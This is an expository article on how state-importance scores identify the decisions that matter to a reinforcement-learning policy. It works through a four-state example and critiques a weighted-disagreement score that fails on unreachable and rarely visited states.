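# Measuring which states matter to a reinforcement-learning policy: state-importance scores and their pitfalls

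## What it means for a state to matter to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called an agent, acts in an environment, collects rewards and penalties, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the agent may encounter. Such policies play video games, control robots and drive cars. Most are now neural networks, and people can rarely work out the rule from a network's weights.

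A policy makes a decision at every time step, so one run can contain thousands of decisions. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjectured that few of these decisions are better than a simple substitute, such as repeating the last action. They tested this on gridworlds (mazes made of squares), a pole-balancing task and several Atari games. The policies did as well as before, or slightly worse, when the substitute acted in most states, often 90% of them.

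If only a few decisions matter, a state-importance score can help find them. It gives each state a number, and a higher number should mean that the decision made there matters more. A tester with a limited budget can start with the highest-scoring states. Someone training an agent can also focus on them. *CARL* (2025), a training method, updates the agent only on actions from states it classifies as high-criticality.

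Researchers do not agree on what to compute, though, partly because they want to know different things. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists several formulas called state importance. One compares the best action in a state with the worst, another compares the best with the average, and a third measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. We need a few standard concepts and a very small example to distinguish the questions behind these formulas.

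### States, values and visits

A state s is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, and a policy is written π. Most of the research assumes a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

The return, G, is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, meaning one run from a starting state to an end. Many researchers discount it. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1:

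G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024) illustrates the effect of discounting in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Setting γ to 1 removes discounting.

Three further quantities describe what the agent can expect from a given point onwards:

- The state value, V(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in s and follows the policy.
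- The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in s and follows the policy after that.
- The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is what the agent gains or loses by taking a once instead of doing what the policy normally does.

All of these depend on the policy, so they can change when the policy does, even if the task stays the same. V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's choices of action in s, so the advantage averages to zero over those choices. If the policy always takes the same action in s, that action has an advantage of zero, and a positive advantage for any other action means the policy could do better there.

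A state can have a high value without mattering, because the agent may be certain to win from it whatever it does next. Conversely, *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a state whose action values differ widely need not be one the agent should aim for. In its Pac-Man experiments with a policy that hunts the ghost, the states with widely differing action values were those where Pac-Man was fairly close to the ghost.

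Visit frequency, written here as ρ(s), is how often a policy enters state s when it runs from the normal starting states. It is the sum, over all time steps, of the probability that the agent is in s at that step. (Murphy's version discounts later visits by γ^t, like rewards.) The most visited states need not be the most important ones, as the pole-balancing task shows. In this task, a cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. Under a trained policy, the pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the decisions that Pouget and colleagues' method ranked highest came when the pole was close to falling.

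### A four-state example

The following task is small enough to check by hand. Every episode starts at a junction, J. There, the action left leads to state L and the action right leads to state R. In L and R, the action forward earns 10 and the action back earns 0, and either action ends the episode. A fourth state, U, works like L, but no action leads to it and no episode starts in it. Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and rewards are not discounted.

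Here are four policies for this task, with the action each one takes in every state and the return it earns from J.

| Policy | J | L | R | U | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | left | forward | back | forward | 10 |
| P2 | right | back | forward | forward | 10 |
| P3 | left | back | forward | back | 0 |
| P4 | right | forward | back | back | 0 |

P1 goes left and then forward, and earns 10. Its value in L is V(L) = 10, with Q(L, forward) = 10 and Q(L, back) = 0, so going back in L has an advantage of −10. P1 would go back in R, which is a bad action, but this doesn't reduce its return because it never reaches R. P3 would take the correct action in R, but it turns left and so never gets there.

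Half of the entries in each row have no effect on the return. They still exist because a policy covers every state, and a neural network outputs an action for any input of the right shape. Some planning methods omit such entries. Murphy describes real-time dynamic programming, which computes a partial policy covering only the states an agent can reach from its starting point.

P1 will serve as the reference policy, whose actions count as the standard, and P2, P3 and P4 will be the comparison policies. The returns give no reason to prefer P1 to P2 as the reference, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The disagreement score is computed from a table like this one. It counts how often the comparison policies depart from the reference and gives more weight to departures by policies of different quality.

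### States that a policy enters, could enter or can never enter

Whether a state matters depends partly on whether anyone gets there. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states on this basis, using a small probability threshold α:

- On-policy states are those that the agent enters with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
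- Off-policy states are those that the agent does not enter in this way, but that some other policy would enter with probability greater than α.
- Unreachable states are all the others.

For P1, J and L are on-policy and R is off-policy. For P2, L is off-policy instead. No policy can reach U.

The threshold α makes no difference in this example because every probability is 0 or 1, but it does matter in a task with some randomness. If α is 0.01, a state that no policy can enter more than once in 200 episodes counts as unreachable, even though agents will occasionally enter it. If α is 0, a state counts as unreachable only if no policy can ever enter it. U is unreachable in this strict sense.

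U counts as a state of the task because the rules define what would happen there. Witty and colleagues give the example of a gridworld in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every move takes it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally. The agent can never get to the upper left corner, but if it were placed there, it could still reach the goal. A screen of random pixels is not a state of the game, because the rules do not define what follows from it. Researchers can use a simulator to put an agent into an unreachable state, and Witty and colleagues did so to see how far a trained agent's skill extends.

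Here, "on-policy" and "off-policy" describe states, always relative to one policy. The field also uses these terms for training methods. In Murphy's account, an on-policy method such as SARSA learns the values of the policy the agent is currently running, while an off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn the best policy's values from data that another policy produced.

### Three questions about importance

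When a tester can run only a limited number of safety checks on a policy, it makes sense to check the states where the task makes a wrong action most harmful. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of the environment to find them. For each action in a state, it computes the highest probability of staying safe that any later behaviour could achieve. The state's rank is the difference between the highest and lowest of these probabilities across the actions.

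At first, the ranking does not depend on the policy's behavior, so a state ranks low if every action leaves a safe way out, even if the policy under test would later miss it. The method gradually adds the policy's behavior. After each round, it looks up what the policy does in the top-ranked states, removes the other actions in those states from the model and computes the ranking again.

Explaining why a policy succeeds instead requires knowing whether its success depends on the action it takes in the state. Pouget and colleagues choose a test of success, such as earning more than a set reward, and a default action, the simple substitute mentioned above. A decision is important if replacing it with the default action tends to turn success into failure. This depends on the policy as much as on the state. A brittle policy can have many important states even in a forgiving task, while a policy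 that recovers well from mistakes may have hardly any.

*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) is close to this second concern, though it uses no default action. It picks an action in the state uniformly at random, follows the current policy from there, and measures how much knowing that action reduces the variance in the return. In its experiments, the top 10% of states by this measure count as critical.

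Someone with several trained policies may instead want to know what separates the good ones from the bad. For that purpose, a state is useful if the two groups behave differently in it. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure, scoring a state by the share of policies that fail when started from it. If all of them fail, the score is zero, because a start that no policy can solve gives no information about a policy's quality. With five policies, the possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

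This score measures how difficult a start is, which is not quite the same as how well it separates good policies from bad ones. If four out of five policies fail from a start, it scores 0.8 whether the one that succeeds is the best of the five or usually the worst. The score also reflects everything a policy does after the start, whereas a comparison of actions would look at one decision. *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement by Learning to Identify Few But Crucial States* (2022) also considers many policies at once. It aims to estimate the value of any policy, whereas most methods learn the value of a single one.

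All of this work scores whole states. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) addresses the separate problem of which features within a state matter. For instance, it calculates how much a navigation agent's x-coordinate contributes to its expected return.

In the four-state task, the tester, the explainer and the person comparing policies disagree about whether the junction J matters. The tester can ignore J, because a reward of 10 is still available in both L and R. J is vital to someone explaining P1, because if P1 is forced to turn right just once, it will go back in R and earn nothing. Someone comparing the four policies learns nothing from J, because one successful policy turns left and the other turns right, and the same is true of the two that fail.

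Whether L matters depends on the policy. Going back there is a mistake for any policy that reaches it, and P1 must avoid that mistake to succeed. P2 never enters L, so it earns 10 even though its table has the wrong action there. The action in L explains why P1 beats P3, the only other policy that enters L. But it doesn't predict return across all four policies, since P1 and P4 both go forward there and P1 earns 10 while P4 earns 0. The action in R doesn't predict return either. Only the action in U matches the returns, with both successful policies going forward and both failing ones going back, even though no episode ever passes through U.

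## Scoring states by weighted disagreement with a reference policy

Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a way to find the states that matter from policies' behaviour alone, which they define as the actions a policy takes over a given set of states. They had evolved thousands of neural networks for the same task, and the inner workings of such networks are very hard to compare. If many policies choose a different action from the best policy in some state, and those policies also do worse overall, the action in that state may be part of the reason.

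The paper counts a state as important if the correct action there is essential for a good reward, or if that action is hard to learn, so that most policies get it wrong. A state may meet only one of these criteria. For example, a mistake could be fatal even though no trained policy still makes it, while a mistake that most policies make may barely reduce their reward.

### From a table of actions to a percentage

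The calculation has seven steps:

1. Collect a set of trained policies and the states that they entered.
2. Rank the policies by return. Policies with the same return share a rank.
3. Take a top-ranked policy as the reference.
4. Feed every state to every policy and record the action, even if the policy never entered that state itself.
5. In each state, mark the policies whose action differs from the reference policy's.
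6. Weight each mark by the difference between the two policies' ranks, divided by the sum of their ranks.
7. Express the weighted disagreement in each state as a percentage.

Step 4 takes a lot of computation when there are many policies and states. In the maze that Stork and colleagues used, 43 policies and 22 states made 946 combinations. They also studied an inverted pendulum, a pole-balancing task in which the cart first has to swing the pole up. For that task, 3,648 policies and about 30 million states would have made more than 100 billion combinations. They reported state scores only for the maze.

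The quality weight in step 6 depends only on ranks. If the reference policy has rank r₀ and comparison policy i has rank rᵢ, the weight is

wᵢ = |rᵢ − r₀| / (rᵢ + r₀)

A policy that ties with the reference gets a weight of zero, so its disagreements don't count. Against a reference of rank 1, a policy of rank 2 gets 0.33, rank 3 gets 0.5, rank 10 gets 0.82 and rank 43 gets 0.95. Falling from rank 1 to rank 3 therefore adds more weight than falling from rank 3 to rank 43. The same fraction appears in the Canberra distance, a measure of how far apart two ranked lists are. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) describes its use for comparing rankings of features, where the top places matter more than the rest.

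Stork and colleagues do not state how they carried out step 7. They give the product of disagreement and weight for a pair of policies and call the result a percentage, but a percentage needs something to divide by. The natural choice is the total weight of all the comparison policies:

score(s) = 100 × (weight of the comparison policies that differ from the reference in s) / (weight of all comparison policies)

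A state then scores 0 if every policy that ranks below the reference agrees with it there, and 100 if they all disagree. The published maze scores fit this reading better than the obvious alternatives. Some squares score 100 when the comparison includes only agents that reach the goal. Dividing by the number of policies could not produce a score of 100, because every weight is below 1. Dividing by the highest-scoring state would give every map at least one score of 100, but the highest score on the map for all agents is 85.

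Under this formula, the score is undefined if every comparison policy ties with the reference, because the total weight is then zero.

### The score in the four-state example

In the four-state task, P1 and P2 earn 10 and share rank 1, while P3 and P4 earn 0 and share rank 2. With P1 as the reference, P2 has a weight of 0. P3 and P4 each have a weight of (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3, so the total weight is 2/3.

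| State | Policies that differ from P1 | Unweighted disagreement | Weight of those policies | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | P2, P4 | 2/3 | 0 + 1/3 | 50 |
| L | P2, P3 | 2/3 | 0 + 1/3 | 50 |
| R | P2, P3 | 2/3 | 0 + 1/3 | 50 |
| U | P3, P4 | 2/3 | 1/3 + 1/3 | 100 |

Without weights, the four states tie because two of the three comparison policies differ from P1 in each state. With weights, U ranks first, although no policy can enter it.

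L, J and R each score 50, but for different reasons. L's score is justified because P3 turns left, goes back in L and loses the reward. J scores 50 because P4 turns right there, but that turn is harmless, since P2 also turns right and earns 10. P4 loses the reward in R, where it goes back. P1 would also go back in R, so P4's mistake doesn't count as a disagreement. R's 50 comes from P3, which has the correct action there but never gets to take it.

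U scores 100 because it is the only state where the actions match the returns. With so few policies, such a match could well occur by chance. If P3 and P4 each chose their action in U by tossing a coin, U would score 100 a quarter of the time, 50 half of the time and 0 otherwise.

The four percentages would stay the same if ties were ranked as in many sports tables, where the next competitor after two tied for first is placed third. P3 and P4 would then share rank 3 and have a weight of 1/2 each.

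### A maze with known answers

Stork and colleagues tested the score on a maze they designed so that they could judge each action by hand. The agent can occupy 22 squares and moves in one of four directions at each step. It has 30 steps to reach the goal, and the shortest path takes 11. Every move carries a small penalty, walking into a wall or moving backward carries a larger one, and reaching the goal earns a positive reward. Nothing in the maze is random, so an agent that walks into a wall receives the same input again and repeats the move until its steps run out.

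The path forks twice, so there are four routes to the goal. The fork at (4,3) (column 4, row 3) is a free-choice state, where both branches lead to the same reward. Stork and colleagues call this a "degrees of freedom state", which they define as a state where several actions lead to the same or a similar reward. They made one branch slightly worse than the other at the second fork, (4,7). A good importance score should be higher for (4,7) than for (4,3).

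Stork and colleagues produced the agents by neuroevolution, which randomly changes the connections and structure of neural networks and keeps the variants that earn more reward. Each of 12 runs evaluated 4,020 networks, or about 48,000 agents in total. Many had followed the same path, so they kept one agent for each distinct set of visited squares, which left 43. Two tied for first place, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily as the reference.

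The planted forks scored as intended, with (4,7) twice as high as (4,3). Stork and colleagues took this as a sign that the measure works. But the maze's design could explain the ratio in a way less favorable to the measure, at least among the agents that reach the goal.

The two equal branches at the first fork are A and B, and the better and worse branches at the second fork are C and D. If the filtered set has one goal-reaching agent for each route, the two that take C tie for first place and the two that take D share the next rank. If the reference takes A and then C, the other first-placed agent takes B and then C and has zero weight. Both D agents differ from the reference at the second fork, so that fork scores 100. Only one of them differs at the first fork, so that fork scores 50.

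The free-choice fork scores lower because the D agents happen to split evenly between A and B. If evolution had never found the route through A and D, the only remaining D agent would differ from the reference at both forks, and both forks would score 100. The zero weight for ties removes disagreements between equally good agents, but the score still counts a worse agent's disagreements whether or not they have anything to do with why it is worse. J has the same problem in the four-state task.

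Several squares in the upper part of the maze also scored high, which Stork and colleagues had not planned. They attribute this to agents that never get that far. Only a minority of the 43 agents reach the upper maze. The rest still have an action for every square there, but training never corrected those actions.

Such squares should score high because an agent that picks one of four directions at random will differ from the reference three times out of four. If every comparison agent did this in some square, the square's score would average 75. A broader set of agents would make the score steadier but leave it near 75, whereas Stork and colleagues assume that these presumably random actions would matter less with a broader set. Networks don't choose evenly among the directions in unfamiliar squares, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

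Stork and colleagues suggest that the measure could also help identify parts of an environment that agents rarely reach, which could be useful for improving exploration. A high score therefore has at least two possible explanations, and a tester can't tell them apart from the score alone.

### Labelling actions with the best agent's rank

The disagreement score doesn't indicate which action is right, so Stork and colleagues add a companion measure, the "action reward rank", which labels each action in a state with the best rank of any agent that chose it. If one action is labeled 1 and another 30, the first is presumably better. In a preprint of the paper, Stork and colleagues suggest that the labels could identify correct actions and reveal free-choice states, since two equally good actions should both be chosen by top-ranked agents.

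The labels were correct at the two planted forks. The two first-placed agents take different branches at (4,3), so both branches are labeled 1.

At (5,5), (4,9) and (5,9), however, the top-labelled action was to walk into a wall. The reference agent never visits (5,5), for example, and would walk into a wall if placed there. It has rank 1 because of the squares it visits, but the measure applies that rank to all its actions, including those for squares it never reaches.

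The two first-placed agents also choose different actions at (5,5), as they do at the free-choice fork, where the disagreement did mean that both actions were good. Stork and colleagues could tell the two squares apart because they had built the maze and knew where the walls were. In an unfamiliar task, a researcher would need another way to check.

The four-state task reproduces the problem. The table below gives the labels as Stork and colleagues define them, then the labels obtained by counting a policy only in states it enters.

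| State | Labels from all policies | Labels from policies that enter the state |
|---|---|---|
| J | left 1, right 1 | left 1, right 1 |
| L | forward 1, back 1 | forward 1, back 2 |
| R | forward 1, back 1 | forward 1, back 2 |
| U | forward 1, back 2 | none |

With all policies included, L and R look like free-choice states, although going back in either one loses the reward. In each state, the label 1 for back comes from a top-ranked policy that never enters that state. The labels single out a correct action only in U.

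Counting only the policies that enter a state corrects the labels in L and R and leaves U unlabeled. The labels would still not be reliable in general, because an agent can make a poor choice and still finish first, for example if it recovers quickly or its rivals make worse mistakes elsewhere. The poor choice would then be labeled 1.

### What the score takes for granted

The first assumption behind the score is that the reference policy is right in every state. Stork and colleagues treat the top-ranked agent's action as the correct one, but they found that this agent chose correctly only on squares it had visited. A top rank is evidence about the path a policy takes but provides little evidence about the rest of the policy's table, as P1's mistake in R illustrates.

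The comparison policies' actions must also be informative about skill in every state. An action can reveal a lack of skill only if the policy had some opportunity to learn a better one. The filtering step in the maze makes this problem worse. Two agents that follow the same path can still differ on squares they never visit, and Stork and colleagues kept only one of them. Their choice could change the scores of those squares, even though it doesn't affect any return.

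The score is also reliable only if a policy ranks low because of the states where it differs from the reference. A rank summarises a whole run, but each disagreement receives the full weight of the rank difference. This works well when there is only one disagreement. In the preprint, an agent of rank 10 chooses the same action as the reference everywhere except at (3,7), where it walks into a wall. Its weight of 0.82 goes entirely to (3,7), the square where it fails.

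The worst agent in the maze is the opposite case. It walks into a wall on the start square and stays there, so one bad action determines its entire return. It would go left on every other square, which differs from the reference's action on many squares it never reaches. The two agents disagree on 16 of the 22 squares, and each of those 16 gets a weight of about 0.95, nearly the maximum, although only the start square should get any weight. Stork and colleagues noted this problem and said that the agent's low rank makes it worse.

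The start square scores low because almost all policies agree there, even though a wrong move there does as much harm as any mistake in the maze. All agents that get stuck at the start have seen only that square, so the filter keeps just one of them, and the other 42 agents it keeps all leave by the same move. The comparison agents have a total weight of roughly 35, so the start square scores about 3 out of 100. Similarly, in the four-state task, the score of L would fall from 50 to 0 if P2 and P3 learned to go forward there, although going back would still reduce the return by 10.

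The two meanings of "important" conflict here. The share of policies that disagree mostly reflects how hard an action is to learn, or how little pressure there was to learn it. The weights are meant to account for the effect on reward, but they are based on the ranks of whole policies, so the calculation never measures what happens after a particular action.

### Does disagreement follow importance at all?

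The pendulum experiment suggests that disagreement can be informative. Stork and colleagues compared the best agent with the one ranked 1,000th, using states from the best agent's runs, and found stretches of time where the two consistently differed. In these stretches, the pole was starting to fall shortly after the best agent had balanced it. The best agent steered against the fall, while the other agent accelerated it. The unweighted disagreements were enough to locate this mistake at a critical moment, but the researchers still had to inspect the states by hand to understand it.

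Research on how policies change during training is less encouraging. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that estimate the value of each action and take the one with the highest estimate. It compares each agent with itself one update earlier. For deterministic policies, it marks each state as in step 5 above, with 1 if the action differs and 0 if it doesn't, and averages the marks over states.

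In a typical run on Atari games, a single update changed the chosen action in about 10% of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, the figure was still about 5%. So two policies one update apart can perform equally well and still disagree in one state out of 20. When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 people who train such agents how many updates it takes to change the action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000.

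Schaul and colleagues found that most of the changes were not between actions that do the same thing, as when a game ignores one of the buttons. The size of the gap between the best and second-best action values did affect the churn, and a training method that widens this gap reduced the churn substantially. This suggests that disagreement is more common where an agent's own estimates make the choice look unimportant, which is the reverse of what the disagreement score needs. However, they compared agents, games and stages of training, so their results don't establish that the pattern holds from state to state.

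A direct test would compare disagreement with the actual consequences of the actions in each state. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DIVER*, ran such a test for a different kind of disagreement. They work with robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. These policies are random, so the same input can produce different movements. Instead of comparing several policies, Park and colleagues draw 32 candidate movements from one policy in the same state and measure how much the policy's internal representations of them vary:

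u = (1/d) × Σⱼ Var(zⱼ)

Here z is the network's internal representation of a candidate, a list of d numbers, and Var(zⱼ) is the variance of the jth number across candidates. The value of u is low while the arm moves through free space and higher just before it grasps an object.

To check whether a high u means that the choice matters, they took 500 states from a simulated kitchen. From each state, they restarted the simulator once for each candidate, carried out that candidate, let the policy continue, and estimated the probability of success. They then subtracted the average probability across the candidates from the highest one. The difference is how much a robot would raise its probability of success by picking the best candidate instead of a random one.

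The rank correlation between u and this gain was 0.493, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the states identically and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Disagreement therefore helps predict consequences in this setting, but squaring the correlation suggests that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the states' ranking by gain.

Park and colleagues trained a second network, a verifier, to choose among the candidates, and gave states with a high u more weight in training. This improved task success by up to 13.6% over executing a single sampled movement, and by up to 3.4% over the strongest alternative they tested.

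The result supports Stork and colleagues' score only indirectly, because the two methods differ on the points where the maze experiment went wrong. Park and colleagues measure u only in states the policy enters, so an unreachable state like U never gets a value. They also don't use a reference policy or ranks, and a policy's failure in one state can't raise the value of another. Free-choice states remain a problem for both methods. If a robot can pick up a cup by the handle or by the rim, its candidates will vary widely, and u will be high even though either grip works equally well.

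## States that policies never or rarely visit

In the four-state task, the disagreement score ranks state U first, although no policy can enter that state. In the maze, some of the highest scores belong to squares that most agents never reach. Both results come from actions that policies would take in states they don't enter, and those actions are weak evidence of skill.

### Why there is always an action to compare

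The pendulum agents that Stork and colleagues evolved output a single number, and the cart drives left if it is above 0.5 and right otherwise. The maze agents take in 70 numbers and always output one of four directions. Both networks therefore produce an action even in states that are new to them.

Training has no direct influence on the action in a state that the policy doesn't enter. For a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the expected return without discounting is

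expected return = Σₛ ρ(s) × r(s, π(s))

where ρ(s) is the visit frequency and r(s, π(s)) is the average reward for the policy's action in s. If ρ(s) is zero, changing the action in s changes neither the visits nor the rewards, so the return stays the same. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, point out that an agent with only one task to solve needs to act well only in the states that its best policy enters. Learning about other states would be wasted effort, and could use up capacity that the network needs elsewhere.

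The agent may have entered some of these states while exploring earlier in training, but it can lose what it learned there. A policy stored as a table has a separate entry for each state, which doesn't change until the agent returns to that state. In a network, all states share the same weights, so an update meant for one state can change the action in another. The policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured came from updates that used as few as 32 recorded steps each, and it was far smaller when they trained a linear function instead of a deep network. Later experience can correct a bad change only in states the agent still enters.

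Actions in states that an agent has never entered may be less random than Stork and colleagues assume. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that a network's predictions often approach a constant as its inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. If policies behave the same way, each agent would have one default action for all very unfamiliar states. Two agents with different default actions would disagree in every one of those states, so this one difference could make many states appear important.

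### Unreachable states

No policy can reach state U, so the action taken there can't affect any policy's return, and U should have a score of zero or no score. The action would matter only if someone changed the task, for example by starting episodes in U. How well would a policy trained on the original task perform then?

Witty and colleagues tested this in 2018 with Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points for each line segment it crosses for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. The researchers built their own version of the game so they could edit its state before play. They removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or moved the player's starting position. Agents always start the normal game from the same position, so they could not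 have met these situations in training.

In one example, marking a single segment as crossed reduced the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The agent did worst when segments were marked as crossed or the player's start was moved. In those cases it mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments.

To check whether the altered games were just harder, Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each type of change. These agents earned 94% of the normal reward with an added segment, 90% with a new starting position, 77% with marked segments and 74% with a moved enemy. The original agents had therefore failed on these changes mainly because the situations were unfamiliar. The exception was removing enemies, where even the agent trained on that change earned only 14%.

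More recent agents have similar weaknesses. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best, still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of them. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes scored better on 13 of the altered games than on the originals. Some of the alterations change the rules, which goes beyond putting an agent in states it could not otherwise reach. For instance, the altered version of Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a road, stops all the cars.

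These failures are further evidence that a high rank does not reliably predict how a policy will act in states it rarely or never visits. The Amidar agents played the normal game well but failed after a small edit to it.

Broader training can make actions in unreachable states more reliable. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped maze whose goal is at the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. Along the shortest paths, the colour always predicts the correct move, so an agent can learn to follow the colour and then fail when the colour is new. If the agent trains from every position it can reach, each colour appears with every correct move, so the colour alone no longer predicts which move is correct.

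Weltevrede and colleagues' method begins each training episode with a period of exploration and then trains the agent from wherever it ends up. In a maze of four rooms, this improved performance on 200 layouts that the agent could not have reached in training. Exploring more was not enough by itself, since a rival method tried more combinations of states and actions but learned less accurate values and did worse on the new layouts. When they tested an earlier version, *Explore-Go*, on 16 games, it seemed to help in three, hurt slightly in two and make no clear difference in the other 11.

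Policies that behave identically throughout their normal task can still differ outside it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate an expert in a taxi simulation, where the taxi has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They then used a formal model of the task to find every state each policy could enter and what it would do there. Of the 100 policies, 82 always completed the five jobs and behaved identically, although they differed in which inputs affected their actions most.

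Gross and colleagues took five policies that behaved identically in a five-job task and asked them to complete more jobs, which led to states that don't exist in the original task. With seven jobs, their chances of success were 0%, 0%, 18%, 94% and 100%. For the states these policies enter in the original task, importance scores would not depend on which policy served as the reference, because they all take the same actions there. Scores for other states could depend heavily on the choice.

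### States closed off by an earlier choice

P2 and P4 visit R but not U, and they depend on choosing the right action in R. Using P1 as the reference means judging them there against P1's action, which is untested.

The reference's mistakes in such states can be systematic. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, show that an agent that settles on one route can learn shortcuts that work only on that route. In one example, a corridor has a key at one end and a door at the other, and the agent has to fetch the key before going to the door. Once it has learned this, it always has the key by the time it gets near the door, so it can decide where to go from its position alone. If the researchers start it near the door without the key, it goes to the door anyway.

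A score based on disagreement can mislead here, because the good policies may all have learned the same shortcut and so make the same mistake near the door. A poor policy that wanders back towards the key is acting correctly, but the score counts this as a disagreement with the reference. Adding more policies trained in the same way would not help, because their errors would not cancel out.

The shortcut depends partly on how the agent learns. PPO, which trains only on the current policy's recent experience, at first improved away from its usual route and then got worse. DQN, which also trains on stored experience from earlier policies, kept working in all three test environments. But in a T-shaped maze, DQN also got worse when Suau and colleagues reduced its memory from 100,000 steps to 10,000.

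A follow-up by Suau (2025), *Breaking Habits*, found that agents trained with advantages performed better away from their usual routes than agents trained with action values. Batch size also affected what the agents learned. Two comparison sets could therefore earn the same returns in the normal task but produce different disagreement scores because of a training choice.

Researchers can find out how a policy behaves in closed-off states by letting something else choose the first part of the route. Witty and colleagues did this in three ways:

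- People played Amidar for a while, and the agent took over from the position they had reached.
- Another trained agent played first, and the agent under test took over.
- The agent played normally, took 10 or 20 random actions and then continued.

The agent generally lasted longer after these changes than in the edited, unreachable positions. More variety in training also helped. An agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions beat the standard agent in every test. It earned almost twice as much reward when it took over from people and in the unreachable positions.

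Both kinds of test measure how well a policy plays from a given state onwards. They can show that the policy plays poorly from that state, but not whether its first action is the cause.

### Rarely visited states

Other states are reachable, and some policies do enter them, but so few that the score rests on a handful of actions. Suppose three policies entered a state and two of them disagree with the reference. The observed disagreement is 67%, which looks high. If the three were independent draws from a large population of policies, the 95% confidence interval for the population's true rate p would come from two equations:

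- At the lower end, two or more disagreements out of three have a probability of 2.5%: 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.09.
- At the upper end, two or fewer disagreements have a probability of 2.5%: 1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99.

The true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%. With 20 disagreements among 30 policies, the interval would be 47% to 83%, and with 200 among 300, it would be 61% to 72%.

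Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because policies are rarely independent. The maze agents came from 12 evolutionary runs, and agents from the same run are often variants of each other. Quality weights make the problem worse, since a few low-ranked policies can supply most of the weight. Stork and colleagues give a single percentage for each square, with no margin of error.

Small samples also distort the ranking. If 30% of policies disagree with the reference in each state, no state should rank above another. But a state that only two policies enter has a 9% chance that both disagree, which gives it a score of 100. If 20 policies enter it, a score of 100 is practically impossible. Sorting states by score therefore tends to put rarely visited ones at both the top and the bottom, only because their scores vary more.

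It can be hard to tell whether a policy ever visits a state. Stork and colleagues ran each pendulum agent from 30 starting positions. A situation that comes up in one run out of 100 has a 74% chance of not appearing in any of 30 runs (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74), and the agent would then seem never to enter it.

Gross and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the reachable states from a model of the task. When they let the taxi take any action that at least one of their five policies would choose, it could reach only 6,209 of the model's 72,064 states. A score computed over all the states would mostly compare actions in states that no mixture of those policies could enter. But no such model is available for most simulators and physical robots.

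### How the choice of states changes the result

Stork and colleagues measured how much the choice of states affects a comparison between agents. They compared the best pendulum agent with the one ranked 1,000th, using states from three agents' runs. The pair differed in 33% of the states from the best agent's own run, 24% of those from the run of the agent ranked 2,000th, and 4% of those from the run of the agent ranked 3,500th.

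The worst agent's runs ended after a few steps, apparently because it drove the cart straight into the edge of its track. The two better agents mostly responded to that situation in the same way. Their difference in skill showed when the pole was nearly balanced, a state the worst agent never reached.

Changing the states doesn't always change the conclusion. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) compares differently trained policies for a simulated dog, using a percentage that describes how they use their range of movement. It calculates this percentage on states from each of five policies and on a mixture of all five. The choice of states shifted a policy's result by up to 6.37 points, but the gap between the highest and lowest policies was about 35 points, and the policies ranked in the same order every time. Repeating a comparison on several policies' states is an easy way to check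 whether the result depends on where the states came from.

Stork and colleagues also looked for the most informative set of states. For every pair of agents, they calculated a behaviour distance, which in the maze is the number of states where the two choose different actions. They then measured the correlation between this distance and the pair's difference in performance.

| States used for each pair | Maze | Pendulum |
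|---|---|---|
| Random sample of known states | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| All known states | 0.29 | not calculated |
| States the best agent saw | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| States both agents saw | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| States one of the agents saw | 0.72 | 0.36 |

In the maze, the correlation more than doubled when states that neither agent had seen were left out. This supports the suspicion that actions in such states are mostly noise.

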